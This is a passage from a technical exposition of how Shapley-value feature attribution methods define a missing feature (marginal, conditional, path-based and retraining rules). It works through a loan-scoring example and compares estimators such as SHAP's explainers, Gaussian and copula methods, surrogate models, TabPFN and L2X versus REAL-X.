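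The word "interventional" can mislead, since the method changes the model's inputs, not the world. Suppose a second lender's model is 10 × x2, where x2 is home ownership. Changing the income field never changes this model's output, so income scores zero. Yet a real pay rise might allow someone to buy a home, which would raise the loan score by 10. An applicant deciding what to do needs to know how the features affect one another, and marginal removal doesn't provide that information. Chen and colleagues describe it as equivalent to assuming a causal graph with no links among the features, and prefer the name "marginal" to avoid the ambiguity.

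Janzing and colleagues go further and conclude that marginal removal is the right way to drop a feature, which other researchers dispute.

### Equal values with unequal scores

Sundararajan and Najmi object that averaging over data can violate symmetry. Their example is f = x1 + x2, where the two features are independent and each is 1 or 2. Feature 1 equals 2 with probability p, and feature 2 with probability q. When both features equal 2, their scores are 1 − p and 1 − q. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, feature 1 scores 0.1 and feature 2 scores 0.9, although both have the same value and the model treats them identically.

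Janzing and colleagues accept the arithmetic but see no problem. The scores explain why a prediction differs from the average, and a value far from its mean contributes more to that difference than one close to its mean. A feature exactly at its mean would contribute nothing. They also point out that the Shapley value's symmetry property still holds, because it requires equal scores only for features that are interchangeable in v. The two features are interchangeable in f, but keeping only feature 1 gives v(1) = 2 + 1.1 = 3.1, while keeping only feature 2 gives v(2) = 1.9 + 2 = 3.9.

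The reply is convincing, partly because Baseline Shapley behaves the same way. With a baseline of (1,2), the case (2,2) gets scores of 1 and 0. The symmetry axiom for Baseline Shapley allows this, since it applies only when the two features have equal baseline values. Sundararajan and Najmi themselves note that the averaged version satisfies symmetry when the data distribution is symmetric in the two features. Their example still shows that unequal scores don't prove that a model weights two features differently. It isn't an objection to marginal removal in particular, because the features are independent, so averaging over values that fit the kept features would give the same scores.

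### Choosing the background data

Averaging over data replaces the choice of one baseline with the choice of a dataset. The lender could compare the applicant (1,1) with any of several groups:

| Background | v(none) | Score of income | Score of home ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Home owners | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Applicants without a home | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Applicants with a high income | 10 | 0 | 0 |

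All four rows are correct for the same model and the same applicant. A high income is less unusual among home owners, most of whom have high incomes, and it does not explain how this applicant differs from other people with high incomes.

In their 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues show how the choice of comparison group changes the explanation of a neural network's prediction. The network was trained on data from an American health survey to predict whether a person will die within fifteen years, and they explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. When they compared him with everyone in the data, his age and sex had a large influence, since the data included many younger people and women. When they compared him only with older men, the influence of sex disappeared, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more. He was active, which is more unusual among older men than in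 the population as a whole. They argue that an epidemiologist would rarely want to compare a 74-year-old man with the general population.

They recommend forming background groups by clustering people on meaningful features that a person cannot change, such as age and sex. To test this, they masked the features that each explanation ranked highest, replacing them with the average values for older men, and measured how the predictions changed. Scores computed against the older-male background did substantially better than scores computed against the general population. But because the test also uses older men as the comparison, it shows that the scores suit that comparison and can't show whether a user should choose it.

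### What SHAP does by default

The tools in the SHAP software have different defaults, according to its 2026 documentation. KernelExplainer, its implementation of KernelSHAP, replaces removed features with their values from a background dataset. The documentation suggests using the whole training set as the background for small problems, and a k-means summary or a single reference value for larger ones. With a single reference value, the average has only one term, so marginal removal amounts to replacing features with a fixed baseline.

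KernelExplainer can also produce zeros unrelated to removal. Since version 0.47.0, released in March 2025 according to SHAP's *Release notes*, it selects only the top ten features by default. In a model with thirty features, a score of zero may just mean that the feature wasn't selected.

For tabular data, the software also offers a component called Independent, which fills in removed values from background rows. By default it uses at most 100 rows, according to the SHAP documentation, so a user who passes 50,000 rows gets an average over a sample of 100. Version 0.52.0, from May 2026, added a log message that appears when this sampling happens. For linear models, the documentation gives the formula above, the coefficient times the difference between the value and the mean, and classes Independent as interventional. Another component, Impute, takes correlations between features into account.

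TreeExplainer, the tool for tree ensembles, has a default removal rule that depends on whether the user supplies a background dataset. With one, it uses marginal removal, and the SHAP documentation cites Janzing and colleagues for the approach. Without one, it weights the branches of each tree by the number of training cases that went down them. In a tree that splits first on home ownership and then on income, the income counts in the home owners' branch come from home owners only. If income is removed and home ownership is kept, the average over income can therefore depend on home ownership. Chen and colleagues class this version as an estimate of conditional removal.

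## Absence as an average over values that fit the other features

Conditional removal takes the substitutes for removed features from cases that share the kept values. If a lender keeps only the fact that an applicant owns a home, marginal removal fills in the income of a random applicant, while conditional removal fills in the income of a random home owner. In symbols,

v(S) = E[f(X), given that X has the values of x for the features in S]

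where X is again a random row of the data. Researchers also call this rule observational or on-manifold. The second name refers to the region of possible inputs that real data occupy, because the average never leaves that region. Like marginal removal, the rule gives a subset extension of f.

For the loan applicant (1,1), v(none) is the average score of all applicants, 5. v(2) is the average score of home owners only. Four in five of them have a high income, so v(2) = 0.8 × 10 = 8. Every applicant with a high income scores 10, so v(1) and v(1,2) are both 10, as under the other rules.

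score of income = ½ (10 − 5) + ½ (10 − 8) = 3.5

score of home ownership = ½ (8 − 5) + ½ (10 − 10) = 1.5

The formula 10 × x1 makes no use of home ownership, but home ownership now gets 1.5 of the 5 points because it predicts income. The same calculation for all four kinds of applicant shows how the credit moves:

| Applicant (income, home) | Loan score | Marginal: income | Marginal: home | Conditional: income | Conditional: home |
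|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 10 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0) | 10 | 5 | 0 | 6.5 | −1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −5 | 0 | −6.5 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −5 | 0 | −3.5 | −1.5 |

A high income counts for more when the applicant has no home, because it is more surprising in that case. If the two features always had the same value, v(2) would be 10 and each would score 2.5. Covert and colleagues note that conditional removal always gives perfectly correlated features equal scores.

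The credit for home ownership also depends on which summary is used. Its leave-one-out score is v(1,2) − v(1) = 0, as it is for any unused feature, because the other features already determine the model's output. The Shapley value gives home ownership credit only because home ownership is added before income in half of the orders. Researchers disagree about whether such credit is a fault.

### Correlated features in a linear model

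Correlation also moves credit between features that the model does use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, study the model

f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3

at the case (1,1,1). All three features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one version of the example, x2 and x3 have correlation r and x1 is independent of both.

Feature 1 scores 1 whatever r is, so we can leave it out. If we know only that one of x2 and x3 equals 1, the average value of the other is r. The four values for the remaining two features are therefore v(none) = 0, v(2) = 2 + 3r, v(3) = 3 + 2r and v(2,3) = 5.

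score of feature 2 = ½ (2 + 3r) + ½ (5 − 3 − 2r) = 2 + r/2

score of feature 3 = ½ (3 + 2r) + ½ (5 − 2 − 3r) = 3 − r/2

With r = 0 the scores are 2 and 3, which are the scores marginal removal gives for every r. With r = 0.9 they are 2.45 and 2.55, and both approach 2.5 as r approaches 1. A negative correlation moves the scores further apart, to 1.75 and 3.25 when r = −0.5.

Under these formulas, feature 2 gets 2 + 3r if it joins before feature 3 and 2 − 2r if it joins after it. Software that samples only some of the orders will therefore get a different answer each time, and the spread grows with r. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, estimates for independent features were exact immediately, while estimates for correlated features needed more samples as the correlation increased.

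### A theorem about partial predictions

Covert and colleagues give the main theoretical argument for conditional removal. Given all the features, a classifier estimates the probability of each class, and a regression model estimates the average outcome. They propose reading partial predictions the same way, so that F(x, S) estimates the outcome given only the features in S. The estimates for different sets S must then be consistent with one another.

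Suppose the loan score is the lender's estimate of the profit on a loan, in hundreds of dollars. The model predicts 10 for four in five home owners and 0 for the rest. Anyone who accepts these predictions and the table of applicants must expect an average profit of 8 from home owners. Marginal removal gives 5 for the same group, which contradicts the model's predictions.

Let q be any distribution over the features. Covert and colleagues call a subset function consistent with q if its estimates obey two laws of probability. The probability that any one of several mutually exclusive events occurs must be the sum of their probabilities, and the probability of A given B must equal the probability of both divided by the probability of B. They prove that for any model f and any q, exactly one subset extension of f is consistent with q, namely the average of f over the removed features' values,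 drawn from q given the kept values. If q is the true distribution of the data, this average is conditional removal.

The proof for a classifier is short:

1. The outcome y must occur together with some combination of removed values. The combinations exclude each other, so the probability of y given the kept values is the sum, over all combinations, of the probability of y together with that combination.
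2. Each term in the sum equals the probability of y given the kept values and the combination, times the probability of the combination given the kept values.
3. The first factor depends on a complete set of features, so it is the model's own output. The second factor comes from q.

Together these steps give

P(y given kept values) = sum over removed values of f(kept, removed) × q(removed given kept)

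The right-hand side contains only f and q, so they fully determine the removal rule. The proof then checks that removing features in stages gives the same result as removing them together. In the loan example, the estimates are 8 for home owners and 2 for everyone else. Half of the applicants own a home, so removing home ownership as well gives ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5, which is v(none). For regression models, the proof applies the same steps to the whole distribution of the outcome and then takes its mean.

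### Which removal rules are consistent

Covert and colleagues use the theorem to sort the existing removal rules:

| Consistent with | Removal rules |
|---|---|
| The true distribution | Conditional removal |
| The true distribution, if the additional models are optimal | Generative models, surrogate models, retraining |
| The true distribution, if all features are independent | Marginal removal, QII |
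| An artificial distribution | QII, the 2010 version of IME, fixed baselines |
| No distribution | TreeSHAP's path rule, spreading neighbouring pixels over a gap |
| Not a subset function | Blurring, LIME's rule for tabular data |

QII appears twice because it draws every feature separately. Its partial predictions are always consistent with an artificial population in which each feature keeps its own distribution but is independent of the others. This population matches the real one if the real features are independent. IME's artificial population also has independent features, but each is uniformly distributed over its range.

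Marginal removal has no such fallback, because it keeps the links among the removed features but breaks their links with the kept ones. Suppose again that f = x1·x2, with data in which both features are 1 half of the time and both are 0 otherwise. Marginal removal gives 0.5 when nothing is kept, 0.5 when only x1 = 1 is kept, and 0 when only x1 = 0 is kept. A weighted average of the last two can equal 0.5 only if x1 is always 1. By the same argument x2 must always be 1, but then the prediction given x1 = 1 would have to be 1 rather than 0.5, so no population of cases fits all of these numbers.

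In the table, the artificial population for a fixed baseline consists only of copies of that baseline. The rule fits this case only if we also stipulate that the other features stay at their baseline values whatever the kept features are. Otherwise, when an applicant's kept features differ from the baseline, they have probability zero in this population, and the formula for conditional probability would divide by zero.

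### What the theorem leaves open

The proof assumes that a partial prediction estimates the outcome. Janzing and colleagues defend an interventional reading, in which v(S) is the average output after someone overwrites some of the inputs. Under that reading, 5 is the right answer for home ownership. It doesn't violate the laws of probability, because it isn't meant to be the expected profit from home owners. Covert and colleagues themselves write that other rules may be preferable for users who mainly want to know how the model calculates its predictions.

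A partial prediction can also be consistent and still inaccurate. If the lender's model is wrong about who repays, the conditional average of its predictions can be just as wrong and still satisfy both laws.

The theorem applies only to outputs that estimate a probability or an average. Many tools instead explain a classifier's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose two equally likely substitutes lead to probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. Their average is 0.7, as the laws of probability require, but averaging the two log-odds and converting the result back to a probability gives 0.75. PredDiff avoids this problem by averaging the probabilities before taking log-odds.

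Covert and colleagues also look to psychology for support. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people who imagine how a bad event could have turned out differently tend to replace a surprising detail with a more ordinary one. Conditional removal similarly gives more weight to substitutes that fit the rest of the case. This is an analogy with how people assign blame, and it offers little evidence of what users need from an explanation of a model. Covert and colleagues say their review of the psychology is far from comprehensive.

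### Counting matching rows

Anyone who wants to use conditional removal has to estimate it, because the true distribution is unknown. The most direct method looks up the rows of the data that match the kept values. Sundararajan and Najmi turn this into a procedure for Shapley values:

1. Choose an order of the features and start with all the rows.
2. Record the average prediction over the rows.
3. Delete every row that differs from the case on the next feature in the order.
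4. Credit that feature with the change in the average prediction, and continue with the next feature.
5. Repeat this for every order and average the credits.

With 100 loan applicants in the proportions of the table, the procedure starts from 100 rows with an average of 5. If home ownership comes first, the procedure keeps the 50 home owners, whose average is 8, and then the 40 of them with high incomes, whose average is 10. Home ownership gets 3 and income gets 2. If income comes first, income gets 5 and home ownership gets 0. Averaged over the two orders, income gets 3.5 and home ownership gets 1.5, as before.

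Counting works when there are few features and each has few values. In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) could use it on a survey of drug use in which ten yes-or-no features predict whether a person has ever taken LSD. Ten such features allow only 1,024 combinations.

The method fails when values are unique. Suppose the lender recorded each applicant's income to the cent and the exact floor area of each home, and no two applicants shared either number. Matching on whichever feature comes first leaves only the applicant's own row. That feature gets the entire difference between the prediction and the average, and later features get nothing. Each feature comes first equally often, so all features get the same score, regardless of how the model uses them.

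Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with the model f = y². In nearly all cases x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, so the average prediction is about 2.5. In one rare case both features are 5 and the prediction is 25. Either value is enough to identify that case, so x and y each get a score of about 11.25, although the model never uses x. They saw the same effect in their diabetes data. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the features, all ten got identical scores, including the seven that their model did not use.

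One remedy is to count rows that nearly match. Sundararajan and Najmi tried accepting rows within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the case on each kept feature. They found that the scores changed with the tolerance, and saw no clear way to choose it.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) uses a smoother version developed by Aas, Jullum and Løland. It measures how far each training row is from the case on the kept features, adjusting for their scales and correlations, and gives closer rows more weight. It then selects the rows with the largest weights until they hold, for example, 95% of the total weight. It combines the case's values for the kept features with each selected row's values for the removed ones, runs the model on each combination and takes the weighted average of the outputs.

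A single setting, the bandwidth, determines how fast the weights fall. A very narrow bandwidth is close to exact matching and has similar problems. A very wide one treats all rows as similar, which turns the method into marginal removal. The choice gets harder as the number of kept features grows, because fewer rows are close to the case on all of them. A bandwidth wide enough to include a reasonable number of rows then starts to break the links between features that conditional removal is supposed to preserve.

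### Assuming a shape for the data

Another approach assumes that the features follow a known family of distributions, so that a formula replaces the search for similar rows. The usual choice is the multivariate normal, or Gaussian, distribution. For two features with means m2 and m3, standard deviations s2 and s3 and correlation r, the distribution of x3 given x2 is again normal, with

mean = m3 + r × (s3 / s2) × (x2 − m2)

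variance = s3² × (1 − r²)

In the linear example above, the means are 0 and the standard deviations are 1, so x2 = 1 gives x3 a mean of r. With more features, matrices take the place of the single numbers. Let m be the vector of means and C the matrix of covariances, with subscript S for the kept features and R for the removed ones. Then the removed features have

mean = m_R + C_RS × C_SS⁻¹ × (x_S − m_S)

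covariance = C_RR − C_RS × C_SS⁻¹ × C_SR

The software estimates m and C from the training data, draws a few hundred sets of removed values from this distribution, runs the model on each and averages the outputs. A linear model needs no draws, because its average output equals its output at the average input. Chen and colleagues found a way to do most of the computation for linear models in advance. They compute two matrices once, which takes time that grows exponentially with the number of features. Each explanation then takes only a few matrix multiplications.

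Real features often have lopsided distributions, as incomes do. A Gaussian copula allows for this by separating the distribution of each feature from the links between features. Olsen and colleagues describe it in three steps:

1. Replace each value by the value with the same rank in a normal distribution. A median income becomes 0, for example, and an income higher than 97.7% of the others becomes 2.
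2. Use the Gaussian formula on the converted data to draw the removed values.
3. Convert the draws back to the original scales by reversing the first step.

The copula reproduces each feature's distribution well, but it assumes that the converted features follow a joint normal distribution. None of these methods handles categorical features such as home ownership directly, so a user would have to encode them as numbers first. Olsen and colleagues also tried two other families with usable formulas: the Burr distribution, which requires positive values, and the generalised hyperbolic distribution, which includes the normal as a limiting case.

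### Models that fill in missing values

Generative models learn the distribution from data without assuming a family. The simplest one in the 2023 comparison, called ctree, uses decision trees. Each tree splits the training rows by their kept features, so that rows in the same leaf have similar removed features. To fill in the removed values for a case, ctree finds the case's leaf and samples from the rows there. It accepts categories as well as numbers, but it needs a new tree for every set S.

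A single neural network can cover every set of kept features. Frye and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses a complete row into a few numbers and a decoder that turns them back into a row. They add a second encoder that receives only the kept features and learns to produce the same numbers as the first, with a suitable spread. To fill in missing values, they run the second encoder on the kept features, draw a set of compressed numbers and decode it. The network depends only on the data, so it can be reused for many models trained on the same data.

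Frye and colleagues check such estimates by measuring the squared difference between the full prediction f(x) and the estimated v(S), averaged over many cases and sets of kept features. The exact conditional average gives the smallest possible error, which is above zero because the kept features don't fully determine the prediction.

| Dataset | Marginal removal | Generative model |
|---|---|---|
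| Drug use | 0.063 | 0.054 |
| Abalone (shellfish measurements) | 0.065 | 0.029 |
| Census income | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.045 | 0.026 |

On the drug data, counting matching rows gives an error of 0.044, so the generative model closed only about half of the gap between marginal removal and the best achievable result. Surrogate models had lower errors than the generative model on all four datasets. The measure shows how well a method estimates the conditional average, which marginal removal isn't designed to estimate, so its larger errors don't show that its explanations are worse.

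For images, methods often use approximations that need less computation. PredDiff fills in a patch of pixels using only the surrounding pixels. FIDO-CA, which searches for the part of an image that best preserves a prediction, uses a network trained to fill holes in pictures. According to Covert and colleagues, it gets strong results from a single fill for each set of removed pixels, while a full estimate would average over many fills.

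### TreeSHAP's path rule

When TreeSHAP, the algorithm behind TreeExplainer, has no background data, it averages over both branches at each split on a removed feature, weighting each branch by the number of training examples that reached it. At a split on a kept feature, it follows the branch that fits the case. It then combines the trees' results as the ensemble does for an ordinary prediction.

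The path rule's result depends on how a tree is built as well as on what it computes. Suppose two trees both compute 10 × x1 exactly. The first splits only on income. If only home ownership is kept, the path rule averages the two branches with equal weight and gives v(2) = 5, so the applicant (1,1) gets 5 for income and 0 for home ownership. These scores match marginal removal. The second tree splits on home ownership first and then on income in each branch. The rule follows the home owners' branch, where 40 of 50 training rows have a high income, and gives v(2) = 8. The applicant then gets 3.5 for income and 1.5 for home ownership, which matches conditional removal.

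A single tree can also mix the two rules, so the path rule matches no distribution. For example, a tree might split on income first and home ownership second, with a different prediction in each of its four leaves. If only a high income is kept, the rule follows that branch and weights its leaves as if four in five of these applicants owned a home. If only a low income is kept, the weights correspond to one in five. These weights imply that income and home ownership are linked. But if only home ownership is kept, the rule reaches the income split first and weights its branches as if half of the applicants had a high income, whether or not they own a home. These weights imply that the two features are unrelated, which contradicts the first two cases.

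Covert and colleagues explain the problem more generally by noting that, at each split on a removed feature, TreeSHAP uses only coarse information about the features that came earlier in the tree. Sundararajan and Najmi report that when they asked Scott Lundberg, who led the work on TreeSHAP, which distribution it assumes, he answered "the distribution generated by the tree". In an ensemble, each tree weights its branches differently.

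A test by Frye and colleagues suggests that the path rule can estimate conditional removal poorly. On the drug data, where counting gave them reliable conditional scores, TreeSHAP's scores roughly followed the marginal ones. They were larger for the most predictive feature and somewhat smaller for the others. Frye and colleagues explain that trees tend to split on the most predictive features first. Near the top of a tree, the rule has few or no earlier splits to take into account, so it averages over the splits there almost as marginal removal would.

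### How the estimators compare

Olsen and colleagues tested the estimators on simulated data for which they could compute the correct conditional scores. They generated eight normally distributed features with correlations from zero to strong, trained models on 1,000 rows and explained 250 predictions. Their comparison included regression methods, which estimate v(S) without generating removed values. The conditional average is the best prediction of f(x) from the kept features under squared error, so a regression trained to predict f(x) from those features estimates v(S). The separate version fits one regression for each set S.

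In most of the simulations with correlated features, methods that assumed a normal or similar distribution were the most accurate, as expected, since the data were normal. Filling in values as if the features were independent worked well when they were independent, and did relatively better with only 100 training rows. When the data's distribution is unknown, Olsen and colleagues recommend either a generative method or a regression of the same form as the model being explained. For example, linear regression was among the best estimators for a linear model without interactions, but did poorly when the model had interactions.

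Running times varied even more than accuracy. In one experiment, the Gaussian method took 37 minutes of processor time, nearly all of it spent running the model being explained almost 16 million times. Separate regressions using projection pursuit, a flexible regression method, took less than two minutes in total, including training. Two neural networks that each covered all the sets took about 8 and 14 hours, mostly for training.

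Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid most of the training by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a table of examples and a set of new rows and returns predictions for the new rows without further training. For every set S, Olsen and Christensen give it the kept features as inputs and the explained model's outputs as the values to predict.

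They tested it on the same real datasets, data splits and models as the 2023 study, and measured error as Frye and colleagues did. The table shows the lowest error TabPFN reached with separate regressions, next to that of a strong earlier estimator. Errors are comparable only within a row, because the models predict different quantities.

| Dataset | Features | Explained model | Marginal removal | Earlier estimator | TabPFN |
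|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, numerical features | 7 | Projection pursuit | 8.679 | Projection pursuit: 1.169 in 2 minutes | 1.135 in 2 minutes |
| Abalone, all features | 8 | Projection pursuit | 9.144 | Autoencoder: 1.180 in 12 hours | 1.142 in 4 minutes |
| Diabetes | 10 | Partial least squares | 0.196 | Linear regression: 0.126 in 2 seconds | 0.125 in 12 minutes |
| Wine | 11 | Random forest | 0.145 | Random forest: 0.071 in 9 hours | 0.129 in 29 minutes |

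The times are only roughly comparable, since TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the earlier methods on an ordinary one. The largest apparent saving, from 12 hours to 4 minutes on the full abalone data, also depends on which method TabPFN is compared with, since projection pursuit regressions had already reached an error of 1.185 on those data in under four minutes. On the diabetes data, the explained model is linear, and a plain linear regression is almost as accurate as TabPFN and much faster.

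Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as slightly worse than tree-based regressions when the explained model is also made of trees. But on the wine data, TabPFN's best error is about 80% higher than the random forest's, and several of its versions do no better than marginal removal. TabPFN seems to follow smooth functions better than the abrupt steps in a forest's predictions, which fits the 2023 advice to use a regression of the same form as the explained model.

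The fifth dataset, Adult, contains census records with 14 features, which form 16,384 possible sets. The explained model was CatBoost, another tree ensemble. TabPFN's error was close to that of the tree-based regressions, and it took three days, compared with 35 days for the comparison method. A version that averages fewer predictions finished in about 11 hours with nearly the same error.

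## Absence as a model trained without the feature

Under the rules covered so far, the original model f runs on an input in which other values replace the removed features. Another way to define absence is to train a model that predicts from the kept features alone. Researchers use three procedures for this, which differ in how many models they train and what those models learn to predict.

| Procedure | New models | What they learn to predict |
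|---|---|---|
| Separate models | One for each set of kept features | The true outcome |
| Training with hidden inputs | One for all sets | The true outcome |
| Surrogate model | One for all sets | The output of f |

### Fitting a new model for each set

With separate models, the partial prediction comes from a model f_S that has only ever received the features in S:

F(x, S) = f_S(values of x for the features in S)

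The 2009 version of IME trains a separate model on each subset of the features and computes Shapley values from the models' predictions. The 2010 version replaces this retraining with uniform random draws of the absent features' values.

Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, needs far fewer models because it removes one feature at a time. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) describes the procedure:

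1. Fit a model with all features to one part of the data.
2. Delete the column for feature j and fit the model again to the same rows.
3. On new cases, measure how much the prediction error grows without feature j.

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) defines the quantity that this procedure estimates as

LOCO score of feature j = E[loss(model without j, Y) − loss(full model, Y)]

where Y is the true outcome. Suppose the true profit on each loan, in hundreds of dollars, is exactly 10 × x1. A model with both features then makes no errors. Without income, the best predictions are 8 for home owners and 2 for everyone else, and the average squared error is 0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 8² = 16. Income therefore scores 16. Home ownership scores 0, because a model without it still has income.

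According to *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024), a nonzero LOCO score means that the feature carries information about the outcome that the other features lack. This holds if both models are optimal and the loss is squared error or cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. A score of zero means that the feature adds no information if the loss is cross-entropy, but not necessarily if it is squared error, because a feature might make an outcome such as profit more variable without changing its average.

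Like other leave-one-out scores, LOCO scores can all be zero when features are redundant. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) objects that LOCO can therefore miss the high value of a whole group of features.

Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, define v(S) as the best predictive performance that any model could achieve with the features in S. Their measure, SPVIM, summarises v with the Shapley value. Performance can be R², the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain. In the loan example, the variance of profit is 25, so home ownership alone explains 1 − 16/25 = 0.36 of it. Income explains all of it, with or without home ownership.

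score of income = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0.36) = 0.82

score of home ownership = ½ (0.36 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.18

These scores describe the population, and their definition doesn't depend on any particular fitted model. Williamson and Feng have in mind questions such as which measurements a hospital should collect to predict patient outcomes. For such questions, a feature's importance to one existing model is at best a proxy for its importance in the population.

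An exact SPVIM score requires a model for each of the 2^d feature sets. Williamson and Feng draw sets at random, using the weights from the regression form of the Shapley value, and fit a model only for the sets they draw. They prove that a number of draws proportional to the number of data rows is enough for the error to shrink at the best possible rate. Many draws repeat the same sets, so they fit fewer models than they make draws. Their confidence intervals account for both the limited data and the sets they left out. In a test on predicting deaths in intensive care, different learning algorithms gave similar importance estimates, as expected if the scores describe the patients rather than a particular model.

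### Training one model for every set

A single model can also learn to predict from any set of features. For each training row, the procedure draws a random set S to keep, hides the other features behind a marker that means "missing", and compares the prediction with the true outcome. Training looks for the model F that minimises

E[loss(F(X, S), Y)]

where the average runs over rows and sets. The marker must not look like a real value. In the loan data, 0 already means a low income, so the model would need another code, such as −1, or an extra input for each feature that records whether it is hidden. This differs from a baseline of zero, which f would treat as a real low income.

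Chen and colleagues point out that this procedure can't explain a model that someone has already trained without hidden inputs, since it changes the training itself. A surrogate model can. It trains in the same way, but its target is the output of the existing model, so training looks for the g that minimises

E[loss(g(X, S), f(X))]

Training the surrogate requires data rows but no true outcomes. When all features are present, it only approximates f(x), so it is an exact subset extension only if v(D) is computed with f itself.

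The random sets can in principle come from any distribution that gives every set some chance, but in practice the choice of distribution matters. If a coin flip decides whether to hide each of 100 features, nearly all sets contain between 40 and 60 features, and the model is almost never trained on very small or very large sets. Covert and colleagues therefore draw the size of the set first, with all sizes equally likely, and then choose its members.

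Frye and colleagues' surrogate was more accurate than their generative model. On the drug data, its error was 0.0441, close to the lowest achievable error of 0.0436. On handwritten digits, its error was 0.0121, less than half the generative model's. The surrogate's errors also varied less across training runs. It needed about a tenth as many model evaluations for equally precise scores, because it returns v(S) directly instead of averaging over many sets of substitutes. But each model to be explained needs its own surrogate.

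### Why all three can give the conditional average

Under ideal conditions, all three procedures give the same partial predictions as conditional removal. For squared error, the argument has four steps:

1. If the choice of S doesn't depend on the data row, the training loss is a weighted sum of separate losses, one for each set. A sufficiently flexible model can minimise each of them.
2. For a given S, all cases with the same kept values get the same prediction. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of their targets.
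3. A surrogate's targets are the outputs f(X). Its best prediction is therefore the average of f over cases with the same kept values, which is conditional removal.
4. The other two procedures use the true outcome Y as the target, so their best prediction is the average outcome given the kept values. If f is optimal, f(X) is already the average outcome given all the features, and averaging it over the removed features gives the same number.

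In symbols, step 4 is

E[Y given kept features] = E[E[Y given all features] given kept features] = E[f(X) given kept features]

For home owners in the loan example, a surrogate that predicts c has an average squared error of 0.8 × (10 − c)² + 0.2 × (0 − c)². The error is lowest at c = 8, the conditional average. Covert and colleagues prove the same result for classifiers trained with cross-entropy.

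A surrogate has to be optimal to match the conditional average of f, but f can be arbitrarily inaccurate. For the procedures that learn from true outcomes, f has to be optimal too.

### What goes wrong when the hidden set depends on the input

Step 1 fails for some well-known methods that choose the set by looking at the input. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, which trains two networks together. A selector receives the whole input and chooses a fixed number of features to keep, which form the explanation. A predictor receives only those features, with zeros in place of the others, and learns to reproduce the output of the model being explained. After training, each explanation takes one pass through the selector, while LIME and KernelSHAP need thousands of runs of the model being explained.

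The choice of features can itself carry information. Suppose L2X may keep one feature per loan applicant, and the predictor's input shows which one is hidden. The selector could keep home ownership for everyone with a high income and keep income for everyone else. The predictor would then learn to output 10 whenever it receives home ownership and 0 whenever it receives income. Its predictions would be perfect, but L2X would name home ownership as the most informative feature for every applicant with a high income. The partial prediction for a home owner would be 10 instead of 8, because the selector hides income only for applicants with high incomes.

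Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found this in practice in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. On handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while keeping a single pixel per image. One pixel's value can't distinguish ten digits that well, but the predictor can infer from its position which digit the selector recognised. They also prove that such codes can be optimal. If the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises each additional feature, the optimal selector keeps at most one feature per case.

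In a related failure, the selector omits a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. The best predictor of death might be a heart scan when troponin is abnormal and a chest X-ray when it is normal. The selector can use the troponin level to choose which scan to keep, then leave troponin out, because the predictor can infer from the choice of scan whether troponin was abnormal.

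Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on sets of features drawn by coin flips, independently of the input. The selector then learns to choose features that let this predictor do well, but the predictor never adapts to the selector's choices, so it can't learn a code. To check explanations, they trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, in the same way. A model retrained on the selected pixels, as in the ROAR test, could also learn the code. The table compares the methods on digits. INVASE is another method that trains its selector and predictor together.

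| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is little better than guessing. The comparison favours REAL-X to some extent, because EVAL-X has the same training objective as REAL-X's predictor. Two other tests don't have this problem. In three synthetic datasets, one feature determined which formula produced the outcome. REAL-X selected that feature every time, L2X in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. But REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE. On one of the datasets, they made up 10.7% of REAL-X's selections and 1.3% of INVASE's. Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of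 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

### When the existing model is wrong

Even with independent sets and perfect training, the procedures give different partial predictions if f doesn't match the true outcomes. Suppose the lender still uses f = 10 × x1, but profit depends on home ownership instead and equals 10 × x2. The table shows the partial prediction for a home owner whose income is removed.

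| True profit | Model retrained on home ownership | Surrogate of f |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × x1 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 × x2 | 10 | 8 |

The surrogate gives 8 in both rows because the lender's model and the mix of applicants are the same. The retrained model learns that home owners always bring a profit of 10, as would a model trained with hidden inputs.

Under retraining, the scores for the applicant (1,1) become 5 for v(none), 10 for v(2) and 10 for v(1,2). If only income is kept, v(1) is 8, because four in five applicants with a high income own a home.

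score of income = ½ (8 − 5) + ½ (10 − 10) = 1.5

score of home ownership = ½ (10 − 5) + ½ (10 − 8) = 3.5

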